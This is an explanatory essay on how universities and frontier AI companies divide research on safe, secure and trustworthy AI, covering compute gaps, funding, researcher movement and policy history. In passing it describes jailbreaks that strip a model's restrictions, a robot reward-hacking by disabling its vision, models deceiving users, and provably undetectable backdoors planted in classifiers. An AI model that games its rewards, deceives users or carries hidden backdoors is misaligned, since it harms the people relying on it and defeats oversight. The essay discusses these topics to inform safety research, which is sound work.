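# What universities and frontier AI companies can each do for safe, secure and trustworthy AI

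## How AI research moved into companies, and what safe, secure and trustworthy mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems able to make predictions, hold conversations, write programs and do other work that once needed a person. For much of its history, universities did most of the basic research. Today a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Universities still publish most of the papers and educate most of the researchers. AI systems can fail in ways that hurt people, and people can attack or misuse the systems, so research is needed into why this happens and how to prevent it. People disagree about how universities and companies should divide that work, partly because of history and partly because of what the words "safe", "secure" and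 "trustworthy" cover.

### From university laboratories to company laboratories

Current AI systems developed from neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of numerical settings called parameters. In the 1990s and 2000s, when most of the field had lost interest in them, a few university groups kept working on neural networks, notably those of Geoffrey Hinton at Toronto, Yoshua Bengio at Montreal and Yann LeCun at New York University. In 2012 Hinton and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network now known as AlexNet in an image-recognition contest and won by a wide margin. They had trained it in under a week on two consumer graphics cards, which any computer science department could have afforded.

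The three formed a company, and in 2013 Google bought it and hired them. Facebook opened a laboratory under LeCun the same year, Google bought the London start-up DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with Sutskever among its founders. The Becker Friedman Institute, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, treats the sale of Hinton's start-up as the beginning of a wider reorganisation. It summarises a study that linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau employment records. Industry employed 48% of these researchers in 2001, well before AlexNet, and 68% in 2019. Moves out of academia sped up around 2017, mostly because young researchers left for large, established firms. That year, Google researchers published "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, the network design underlying today's language models. The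 timing does not establish that the paper caused the moves.

Important research was happening outside universities long before AI research moved into companies. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, point to AT&T's Bell Labs and the RAND Corporation, and note that Bell Labs contributed to at least nine Nobel Prizes. But Bell Labs almost always made these contributions with academic partners, and public money paid for a great deal of the basic science around it. In Chesterman and Loy's account, AI is different because its breakthroughs depend on data and computing power that companies own and universities cannot get on comparable terms. They also say that the intellectual foundations of generative AI first appeared in universities. That is fair for neural networks but less so for the Transformer, which came out of Google.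 Company laboratories were producing basic ideas as well as scaling up other people's before cost became the main obstacle for universities.

This cost is mostly compute, the processing power needed to train, run or study models, which researchers count in chips or arithmetic operations (FLOP). 2020 is a reasonable date for when compute outgrew university budgets, though no single date marks the change. From around then, an ordinary research grant could no longer pay for building a leading language model. That year OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and reported that training it had taken about 3 × 10²³ operations. This is more than 100,000 times what two graphics cards could have performed in the week they spent training AlexNet. In 2021, according to Chesterman and Loy, the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, and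 Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

### What the three words mean

AI safety means preventing harm from an AI system's own errors or unintended aims, or from its misuse. If a medical program recommends the wrong dose for children because its training data contained few of them, that is a safety failure. AI security means protecting AI systems, their weights (the trained parameters) and their data against people who attack or steal them. If a thief copies the weights of an unreleased model, that is a security failure, even if the model works as its makers intended. AI is trustworthy when outsiders have evidence that it is reliable, fair and accountable and that it protects privacy. A bank's loan-scoring program has some claim to being trustworthy once independent auditors have found it accurate and even-handed, but not before then, however good it is.

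An AI system can be safe without being secure, or the reverse. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives an example of each. A self-driving car can drive safely under normal conditions even though an attacker could take it over remotely, and a medical system can protect its data from thieves but still harm patients through bias.

They explain the difference in method with an example from communications. Alice sends Bob a message, which noise on the line may corrupt. She adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob recomputes it to see whether the two agree. This works well against noise but fails against Eve, an intelligent adversary who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To protect against Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob hold. Bob receives a wrong message in both cases, but solving one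 problem does not necessarily solve the other.

Statistics are also more useful for safety than for security. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, observe that a safety engineer with enough data can usually estimate how often accidental faults occur. A security engineer gains less from such an estimate, because an attacker who finds a fault that would occur by chance once in a million uses can trigger it every time. Good behavior in ten thousand ordinary conversations is therefore some evidence that a model is safe but very little evidence that it is secure, so security research tends to reason about the worst case.

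Misuse is hard to classify as a matter of safety or security. Lin and colleagues separate the two by intent, treating unintended harm as a safety problem and deliberate attack as a security problem. Qi and colleagues separate them by what needs protecting, so that safety protects the world from the system and security protects the system from malicious outsiders. Suppose someone who intends harm asks a chatbot for help making a poison, and it helps without being tricked. This is a security problem if classified by intent, but a safety problem if classified by what needs protecting, since nobody has tampered with the chatbot and the harm falls on people outside it. The definition of safety above includes misuse, so it follows Qi and colleagues' approach, as does the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence for governments.

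Some events are both safety and security problems, however one distinguishes the two. One example is a "jailbreak", an input that gets a model to drop its restrictions. Critics of jailbreak research have said that the bomb-making instructions jailbroken models produce are too naive to endanger anyone. Qi and colleagues answer that a restriction attackers can remove has failed as a security measure, even if the consequences are mild for now, and that studying such failures at this stage is good preparation for more capable models.

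"Trustworthy" is the loosest of the three words. NIST, the US government's standards agency, treats safety and security as parts of trustworthiness in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its AI risk framework. A trustworthy system also does its job accurately and dependably, protects privacy, keeps harmful bias in check, and is open enough that people can understand its outputs and hold somebody to account for them. NIST warns that systems can be "highly secure but unfair", and that strengthening one trait may weaken another, as when protecting privacy reduces accuracy. It also gives a reason for tying the word to evidence, which is that a transparent system may still be inaccurate or insecure, but these faults are hard to detect in an opaque one.

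### How the phrase entered policy

The words "safe", "secure" and "trustworthy" came together in US policy on 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) groups the commitments under the three words. Safety meant testing models before release, with outsiders taking part. Security meant protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal insiders. Trust covered the rest, including labels for AI-generated images, research on bias, and the use of AI against cancer and climate change.

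In October President Biden used the phrase in the title of Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The first of the order's eight principles was that AI "must be safe and secure", which it said required "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". Its opening section called for a society-wide effort by government, the private sector, academia and civil society, but did not say what each should do.

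The phrase reached the UN on 21 March 2024, when the General Assembly adopted *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) without a vote. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 states, including China, co-sponsored the text, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). The resolution sets goals but creates no rules, according to a legal note, *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy...* (2024). The note traces the wording to the October order, but the July commitments had used it three months earlier, and "trustworthy AI" alone had appeared in principles the G20 countries issued in 2019.

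President Trump revoked the US order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Another order that month, in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review all agency actions taken under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of "America's global AI dominance". The UN resolution remains, and the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" is still in use. The phrase has wide agreement, but the parties never settled what its words require.

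### Who does safety research

AI safety research has always involved more than one kind of institution. Lin and colleagues trace the early concern to discussions, from the mid-2000s, of hypothetical machines far more capable than people, a subject that few university departments or companies then took up. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) did more than any other paper to turn this concern into ordinary machine-learning research. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google wrote it with John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley.

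"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used a cleaning robot to illustrate how AI systems could cause accidents. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter (a negative side effect). If its designers reward it for seeing no dirt, it might disable its own vision (reward hacking). It might also need more supervision than people have time to give, try something dangerous in order to learn, or meet conditions unlike those of its training. Researchers in universities or companies could study all five problems on small models. Security research on neural networks also came from both. The 2013 paper that made adversarial examples widely known had authors at Google, New York University and Montreal. It showed that changes too small for a person to notice can make a network misread an image.

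Of the six, Amodei and Olah were later among the founders of Anthropic. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley and helped to found Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems. Christiano moved to OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, another non-profit. Its evaluation team became METR, which tests what frontier models can do without human help. In 2024 Christiano joined the US AI Safety Institute, a government body inside NIST.

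Britain had set up its own institute in 2023. It is part of the science ministry, and in 2025 it changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute, so the choice between the two words matters to governments as well as scholars. Such institutes test models, often under agreements with the companies, and bring academics together. For example, more than 100 independent experts write the International AI Safety Report, with Bengio as chair and a secretariat in the British institute.

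Funders are the remaining group. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until 2025, pays for safety research at universities and non-profits. It also co-funded the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with the US National Science Foundation. Qi and colleagues note that this programme excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, while DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a separate programme for that research. An academic who wanted to study accidents and attacks together therefore had to apply to both programmes.

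### Two ideas from economics, and four views

Arguments about who should do this research rely on the idea of a public good, which many can use at once and from which it is hard to exclude those who do not pay. One example is a published method for detecting that a model is deceiving its users. If one company pays for the work, its rivals, regulators and the public can all use the result. Because the company bears the whole cost and gets only a fraction of the benefit, markets tend to supply too little of this research. Much safety work, however, mainly benefits the company that does it, such as teaching its own chatbot not to insult customers, so the company has every reason to pay. Where research is a public good, the argument implies that someone other than the market should fund it, but a government could give that money to a company, a non-profit or its own institute rather than a university.

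Comparative advantage concerns who should do a task when one party is better at everything. In an invented example, a company team can complete either six tests of frontier models or three basic results about why models fail in a year, and a university team can complete either one test or two results. The company is better at both, but it gives up two tests for each basic result, while the university gives up only half a test. If both teams split their year evenly, they produce 3.5 tests and 2.5 results in total. If the university works only on basic results and the company spends a sixth of its year on them, they produce five tests and the same 2.5 results.

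The Becker Friedman Institute writes that the infrastructure modern AI requires has "shifted the comparative advantage away from universities". That is plausible for building large models. Strictly speaking, though, nobody can have a comparative disadvantage in everything, so a university that has become relatively worse at training frontier models has become relatively better at something else. The concept is also limited because it takes each party's equipment as given, when public money could change it. It also assumes that a result is worth the same whoever produces it, but a test of a company's model may be worth more if the company did not conduct it.

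These points have led to four views of what universities should do. The first is that they should work on foundations, the general knowledge about why AI systems fail and how to measure or guarantee their behaviour, because this knowledge isn't tied to any single product and companies have too little reason to pay for it. The second is that safety research belongs inside the frontier developers, since they have the models, the compute and the authority to change what they release. The third is that universities should act as independent examiners, or "honest brokers" in the words of the president of ETH Zurich (Mesot, in *Scaling trustworthy AI*), who check what companies build and what they claim about it. The fourth is that universities should regain the means for large-scale open research, so that scientists who don't answer to any company can build and study large models themselves.

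## What universities and companies each have to work with

Companies have far more compute than universities, have the newest models and pay higher salaries. Universities have a steady supply of doctoral students and more say over their research topics, but their safety research relies on grants that are small compared with the cost of training one frontier model.

### Compute

Companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey of the field. Universities built one, companies and universities built five together, and other organisations built two. Universities led such counts every year until 2014, and in 2023 they still built 15 notable models to industry's 51, according to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024).

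The 2025 figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models. Its staff mark a model as notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, the best performance of its time on a recognised test, or comparable historical importance. A model also qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. Staff can add others at their discretion. A company's model can therefore qualify on training cost alone, whereas a university's model from 2025 had little time to collect 5,000 citations before Stanford HAI took its snapshot in February 2026. Stanford HAI warns that the list does not cover every model. The count is good evidence of who builds large models, but not of who finds new attacks, proves theorems or designs tests, because the database does not record that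 work.

Most AI research runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of how many GPUs academics could use. The survey was shared for three weeks by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, and 50 researchers at 35 institutions replied, most of them PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, then Nvidia's newest data-centre chip, and 85% had no budget for renting machines in the cloud. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's equipment at three out of five or lower. Because the respondents were volunteers rather than a random sample, researchers short of GPUs may be overrepresented.

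Larger and more recent studies found about the same number, though. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined 5,889 conference papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large models that people adapt to many tasks. Among the papers that reported how many GPUs they used, the median was four. The mean was 46 because a few papers used far more. The researchers also surveyed 229 first authors and could compare their answers with the published number for 140 papers. For 46% of these papers, the author had used more GPUs than the paper reported, often for unpublished experiments.

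Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected the GPU details in papers from three leading conferences on language processing. They multiplied the number of chips in each paper's largest setup by the chips' peak speed. The median for 2025 was 1,248 trillion operations per second, the peak speed of four A100s (the generation before the H100). The sample includes company papers, which tend to report bigger machines, so the typical university setup is probably somewhat smaller. The median in 2020 was about 91 trillion, so ordinary researchers' hardware became roughly 14 times faster in five years. Over the same period, the compute used for the largest known training runs grew more than 1,500 times. Peak speed and total compute are different quantities, but the gap in growth is much too large to be explained by that.

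Some universities are buying bigger machines, but on a much smaller scale than companies. In 2024, Princeton announced that it would buy 300 H100s in the same week that Meta announced it would buy 350,000, according to Stanford HAI. Universities also share their large machines among many users. Australian universities averaged 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, or about one for every three people, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025). Company purchases have kept growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, at the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026.

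A short calculation gives a sense of the difference. Suppose a university team has four H100s to itself for 30 days. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they average 40% of that. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, and the total is

4 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in 2025. That is some 120,000 times the university team's compute budget, so the four chips would need about 10,000 years. The estimate is uncertain because it relies largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* calls "often vague". But the conclusion doesn't depend on it. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives a range that starts at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 12,000 times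 the team's budget, though Epoch AI labels this estimate speculative.

Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long it would take to train several existing models from scratch on typical academic hardware, such as a set of four chips. They timed a few training steps on each machine with different combinations of memory-saving settings, then multiplied the best time by the number of steps in the original run. The table gives their results for Pythia, a family of language models that researchers use for experiments.

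| Size of model (parameters) | Days on four RTX 3090s (consumer cards) | Days on four A100s | Days on four H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 410 million | 35 | 12 | 6 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 8 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 31 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 69 |

A month on four H100s is about enough to train a model with 2.8 billion parameters, whereas GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. With the best settings, training a one-billion-parameter model on four A100s took 18 days, instead of the 41 it would have taken with default settings.

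Training a model from scratch also takes much more compute than fine-tuning one (training it a little further on a small set of examples), running it or examining its internal workings. In the survey, 70–80% of academics used their GPUs for work such as fine-tuning, running models and training small ones, 57% for analysing models, and only 17% for training models of up to a billion parameters from scratch. Much safety and security research fits within these limits. A student with four GPUs can test whether fine-tuning removes a model's refusals or look inside the model for signs of deception, and a theorist may need no GPUs at all. But four GPUs are not enough to observe failures in a frontier training run, or to check whether a safety method still works on a model a thousand times larger.

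Small budgets have not stopped academics from writing influential papers. In Chen and colleagues' data for 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84–90% of the total computing power but only 27–32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. These results cover only papers that disclosed their hardware, and citations measure attention rather than usefulness. The data also exclude experiments that researchers never attempted because they could not afford them.

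### Models and data

A frontier developer's staff can study the weights of its newest model, versions saved during training, the training data and logs of what users do with the model. Outsiders get much less. According to Stanford HAI, 45 of the 95 notable models from 2025 were available mainly through an API, which lets customers send a model questions and receive its answers. Developers released 80 of those 95 models without their training code and only four with open-source training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped publishing the number of parameters and the amount of training data for several of their largest models.

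Academics therefore do most of their detailed work on open-weight models. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's Llama models were the most common choice in the papers they examined, ahead of closed models such as OpenAI's GPT series. With the weights, a researcher can fine-tune a model, alter its internal workings and rerun an experiment years later on exactly the same system. Rerunning it through an API is impossible once the company updates or retires the model. But without the training data, the researcher usually cannot trace a bad behaviour to the examples that caused it. Findings on open models also may not hold for frontier systems.

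Companies also have records of real use. A company's safety team can use its logs to find out how often people ask a chatbot for medical advice, or how an attacker got around the chatbot's restrictions. A university team has to ask for researcher access, collect conversations from volunteers, or invent plausible ones. But many universities have hospitals with patient records, and universities have ethics boards and long experience of experiments on people. These are useful for studying questions that can't be answered from logs of a model's outputs, such as whether doctors notice when the model's advice is wrong.

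In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argued that industry had come to dominate computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers, which MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* calls the "three key ingredients" of modern AI research. Thompson told MIT Sloan that the team's research showed academics were being "priced out". This is true of building large models, but the survey and citation evidence gives no reason to think it is true of AI research in general.

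### People

The best evidence on where AI researchers work is *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which the Becker Friedman Institute summarised. It uses Census records of the 42,000 researchers' jobs and earnings, and counts people as AI researchers if they published most often on AI or a closely related subject. Earlier studies relied on surveys or on publications alone, so they tended to lose track of people who left universities and stopped publishing. The study found that 68% of AI researchers worked in industry by 2019, but it counts everyone outside higher education as working in industry, including people at hospitals and non-profit laboratories.

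Pay has diverged most at the top. In 2015 dollars, the 99th percentile of annual earnings for AI researchers rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021 in industry, and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. The industry figure is probably too low because it leaves out unexercised stock options. Average academic pay in AI fell by 22% after inflation, at least partly because the field's rapid growth brought in more doctoral students and part-time teachers, who earn less, so professors did not necessarily take cuts of that size. Average pay for academic scientists of all kinds hardly changed.

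The share of academic AI researchers who move to industry each year is small but has grown, from about 2.2% around 2010 to about 3.4% by the early 2020s. Among those under 40, the rate rose from 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. Roughly 70% of those who left stayed in industry over the next five years. Universities may also be losing some of their most promising people. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, which used a different publication database, found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave, and that their later work tended to be less novel and less influential.

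Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who went to industry with academics who changed universities. Both groups had been willing to change jobs, so the comparison is fairer than one between people who left and people who stayed. Three years later, those in industry were 30 percentage points less likely to publish a paper in a given year, and they published about 64% fewer papers. They obtained 530% more patents, but few had patented anything before, and their chance of getting a patent in a given year rose by only six percentage points. Their earnings rose by 63% relative to those who changed universities.

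These results may not fully apply to safety research. The study covers all of AI, and a safety researcher at a company might publish more, or less, than a colleague who works on advertising or speech recognition. The job moves in the comparison took place between 2004 and 2018, and the earnings data end in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Pay at the top has almost certainly risen since. Still, if company safety researchers behave at all like the people in this study, much of what they learn stays with their employers.

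Companies now hire most of the AI researchers that universities train. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry. By 2011 the split was about even, and by 2020 nearly 70% went into industry. Universities pay for much of their students' training, often with public money, but the students' first employers get most of the benefit. The researchers who stay in academia are older, with a median age of 42, compared with 37 in industry.

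Some people have avoided choosing between a university and a company by working for both, as LeCun did for years at New York University and Meta. In Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), some professors see no change in how common this is, while Bari, a New York University academic, says competition for talent has made it rarer. Akcigit and colleagues found that AI academics got a growing share of their income from second jobs after 2017, using records that leave out most consulting work. These arrangements keep experienced supervisors in universities but give companies a claim on the supervisors' time.

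People can now enter safety research through short fellowships that do not require a PhD. The Anthropic Fellows Program and MATS, a non-profit programme that began in Berkeley, each pair newcomers with an experienced researcher for several months and give them a stipend and compute. An American doctorate usually takes five years or more at a modest salary, so a student who mainly wants to work on current models may reasonably prefer a fellowship, especially if it could lead to a job at a frontier developer. A doctorate gives students more time to learn the mathematics or experimental methods of another science, and to attempt a problem that may not produce results for two years. Some people do both, either by starting a PhD after a fellowship or by taking a fellowship partway through a PhD.

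### Money for safety research

Much of the public money for university safety research has come from Britain. Its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million to pay for research on making AI systems do what people intend. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and funded 60 projects. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the fund could also provide cloud computing credits for experiments that a university could not otherwise run.

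Some of the funded projects are ones a company would have had little reason to start. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules, incentives and information could keep an advanced AI system under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model a training run will produce. One grant went outside universities, to LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded. The fund has both public and private backers. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support it.

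It is unclear whether the funding will continue. When the awards came out, the UK government promised a second round (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The UK AI Security Institute now says on the programme's page, *The Alignment Project*, that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. Professors who take on doctoral students must be able to pay them for years, and a single round of grants is a poor basis for that commitment.

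The UK AI Security Institute's other programmes are smaller. It chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications for seed grants of up to £200,000 each, to protect infrastructure and public services from AI-related risks, according to its *Strengthening AI resilience*. It also has a Challenge Fund open to universities and non-profits in Britain and abroad. The institute normally pays these grants monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on agreed milestones. A large university can cover salaries until the money arrives, but this is harder for a small non-profit. Milestones also suit projects whose steps researchers can predict.

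Elsewhere, governments have generally paid for safety research through wider programmes. Canada gave its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years, part of which supports academic research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. DARPA's AI Quantified programme funds work on mathematical guarantees of what AI systems can do, and DARPA commonly funds university teams alongside contractors. Ordinary grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pay for students and equipment in computer science departments across the United States, matter more than its joint safety programme with Coefficient Giving.

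Those ordinary grants have become harder to get. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the NSF's total funding held steady in the 2025 financial year but went to fewer, larger projects. The agency made about 20% fewer new grants, and the success rate fell from 26% to 19%. Richer departments have generally done better. In a survey of 57 American computing departments, annual research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the most recent year, while spending at the 25th percentile barely changed. A department at the lower end can still employ a good theorist but will struggle to buy and maintain a GPU cluster.

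Philanthropies are the other main source of funding. Coefficient Giving funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the year before the British fund began, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. In early 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced $10 million for 27 projects at about the same time. Companies and philanthropies also jointly finance the AI Safety Fund, which has had just over $10 million since 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Its recent grants included one to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign for testing the cyberattack abilities of AI agents, and one to Toronto for studying how groups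 of AI systems might regulate one another through sanctions.

All these sums are small by industry standards. In 2023 Google used almost $200 million of compute to develop Gemini Ultra, according to Stanford HAI. The Alignment Project's £27 million, or about $36 million, would have paid for less than a fifth of that. The comparison is a little unfair to the grants, which can pay for theorists' salaries rather than training runs, but it shows why even a large grant cannot turn a university group into a small version of a company laboratory.

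Safety researchers in China who work outside the state and companies have much less private money to apply for than those in the West. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, estimates that Western philanthropists give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety of all kinds, and describes independent safety work in China as having "basically no money". The estimate is the author's own and its range is wide, but even a considerable error would not close the gap. Chinese charities received about $21 billion for all causes in 2023, 77% of it from companies, compared with $557 billion in the United States.

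The author, who used to live in Beijing, attributes this more to law and politics than to a lack of concern about AI. China has hundreds of billionaires, but its 2016 Charity Law places charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and donors mostly choose approved causes such as health and education. Another 2016 law, overseen by the public security authorities, requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner. A foundation in San Francisco therefore cannot simply send a grant to an independent group in Shanghai.

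In China, state institutions do much of the research on AI safety. The government-backed Shanghai AI Lab accounts for about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese research on frontier AI safety, but it also builds its own models and has to divide its resources between the two. For graduates who want to work on safety full-time, the main options are what ChinaTalk calls an "underfunded PhD track" and a small number of jobs. This makes universities more important in China than in the West, where someone with an unusual idea can also take it to a non-profit.

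### Time and freedom of subject

Company researchers can usually start work sooner than academics. If a safety team finds a worrying behaviour in a new model, its managers can assign people and chips to the problem the same week. An academic without spare funds has to apply for a grant first. The Alignment Project took about seven months from its launch to its first awards. Epoch AI reports that the compute behind frontier models grows about fivefold a year, which is about two and a half times in seven months. Once the work is under way, some of the academics Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed still wait two or three days to use their institution's GPUs, and longer before conference deadlines.

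Academics also lose working time to fundraising. Allen and Taufer describe professors who must act as budget planners, project managers and compliance officers, and who get nothing for the time they put into unsuccessful proposals. At a 19% success rate, most proposals fail. Professors at universities with few administrative staff do more of this work themselves and also teach more. Company researchers have distractions too, such as product launches, but they rarely have to write proposals to keep their jobs.

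Over longer periods the advantage can shift to universities. A tenured professor can spend ten years on a question nobody else considers urgent, as long as the work is cheap. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun did this with neural networks, and some early safety research began in a similar way. The ChinaTalk author recalls that many ideas now fairly mainstream in AI safety sounded like science fiction in 2019, and that this distance from politics let people pursue strange or unpopular questions. Many of those people worked at non-profits, though, so this freedom is not unique to universities.

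Academics do not use all the freedom they have. In Hao and colleagues' survey, the median project took 123 days, which is closer to the time between conference deadlines than to a decade. Students need publications before they graduate, and assistant professors need grants before they come up for tenure. Allen and Taufer worry that these pressures push academics towards whatever funders currently favour, and that universities then hire and buy equipment to match. They argue from experience rather than measurement, but the incentive is easy to see. An assistant professor who wants to spend five years studying why a training method produces deceptive models may sensibly choose a topic that will yield three papers and a grant before the tenure decision.

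## The case for universities to work on the foundations of safety and security

A tenured academic with years to spend on one question still has to choose the question. The first of the four views is that universities should choose the foundations of safety and security. The argument has four premises:

1. Universities cannot compete with companies in building frontier models.
2. Companies produce too little safety knowledge of the kind that their rivals could use for free.
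3. Much foundational work depends on insight more than on scale.
4. Foundational knowledge becomes more valuable as AI systems become more capable.

If these are true, universities lose little by leaving frontier models to companies, and they are free to do work that companies neglect and the world will increasingly need.

### How well the premises hold up

Chesterman and Loy write that universities "should not — indeed cannot" compete with companies at the technological frontier. The figures on compute make this hard to dispute, at least until governments pay for much larger machines. But they want universities to judge the quality of research, keep knowledge reproducible and act as a counterweight to private interests; they don't conclude that universities should turn to foundations. Universities that give up on frontier models could do several other jobs, so the case for foundations also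 depends on the other premises.

The US government claims that companies neglect some of this research. DARPA is working with the NSF to set up a programme of university-led projects. Its guide for applicants, *AI Forge* (2026), argues that national security needs AI that works in life-or-death situations and meets strict certification standards. The guide says private industry leaves this research "underfunded and under-explored" because it has no immediate commercial payoff. This differs slightly from the argument about public goods, which is that a company may neglect a problem because rivals would get the solution for nothing. Here, the company may neglect it because few customers would pay for the solution. Both arguments are about incentives, so neither can show how much research is actually missing.

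The claim that insight matters more than scale has support from the head of a frontier developer. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called interpretability a natural fit for academic and independent researchers. He wrote that it has "the flavor of basic science" and that many parts of it don't need huge computing resources. He also encouraged neuroscientists to take it up, since collecting data from an artificial network is much easier than from a brain.

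The history of the subject partly supports his view. Early researchers found a few neurons in image models that each represented a single concept, such as a car. In language models, most neurons responded to many unrelated words. The explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across many neurons. Amodei credits a 2016 paper by Sanjeev Arora of Princeton and colleagues with describing the basic idea, and traces it back to the mathematics of signal processing. Anthropic and others later used a technique from signal processing, the sparse autoencoder, to separate the patterns. Anthropic found more than 30 million of them in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model it released in 2024. The idea came from a university and took few resources to develop, but using it on a commercial model required a company's compute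 and access to the weights.

Some foundational results need no computer. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, all at universities or academic institutes, proved that whoever trains a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) can plant a backdoor in it, a secret way of changing its answers. If standard assumptions in cryptography hold, nobody who can only submit inputs and see the outputs can find the backdoor in any reasonable time, so ordinary testing can't rule one out. This matters to a hospital or bank buying a model from a supplier it doesn't trust, and no training run, however large, would have established it.

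Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that nearly all of industry's investment goes into one design, Transformers trained on fixed datasets, whereas many of the major advances in AI came from new computational ideas. The Transformer itself came from a company, however, so such ideas do not come only from universities. The paper grew out of an NSF workshop on neuroscience and AI and is mainly about making AI more capable and less brittle, so it supports the general case for ideas over scale better than any specific point about safety.

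Academics haven't always welcomed the work that Amodei thinks suits them. He says he has heard that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected a popular workshop on interpretability for reasons that seemed to be pretexts. Stanford linguist Christopher Potts writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that interpretability researchers are used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. A subject that suits universities can still struggle there if hiring committees and reviewers don't respect it.

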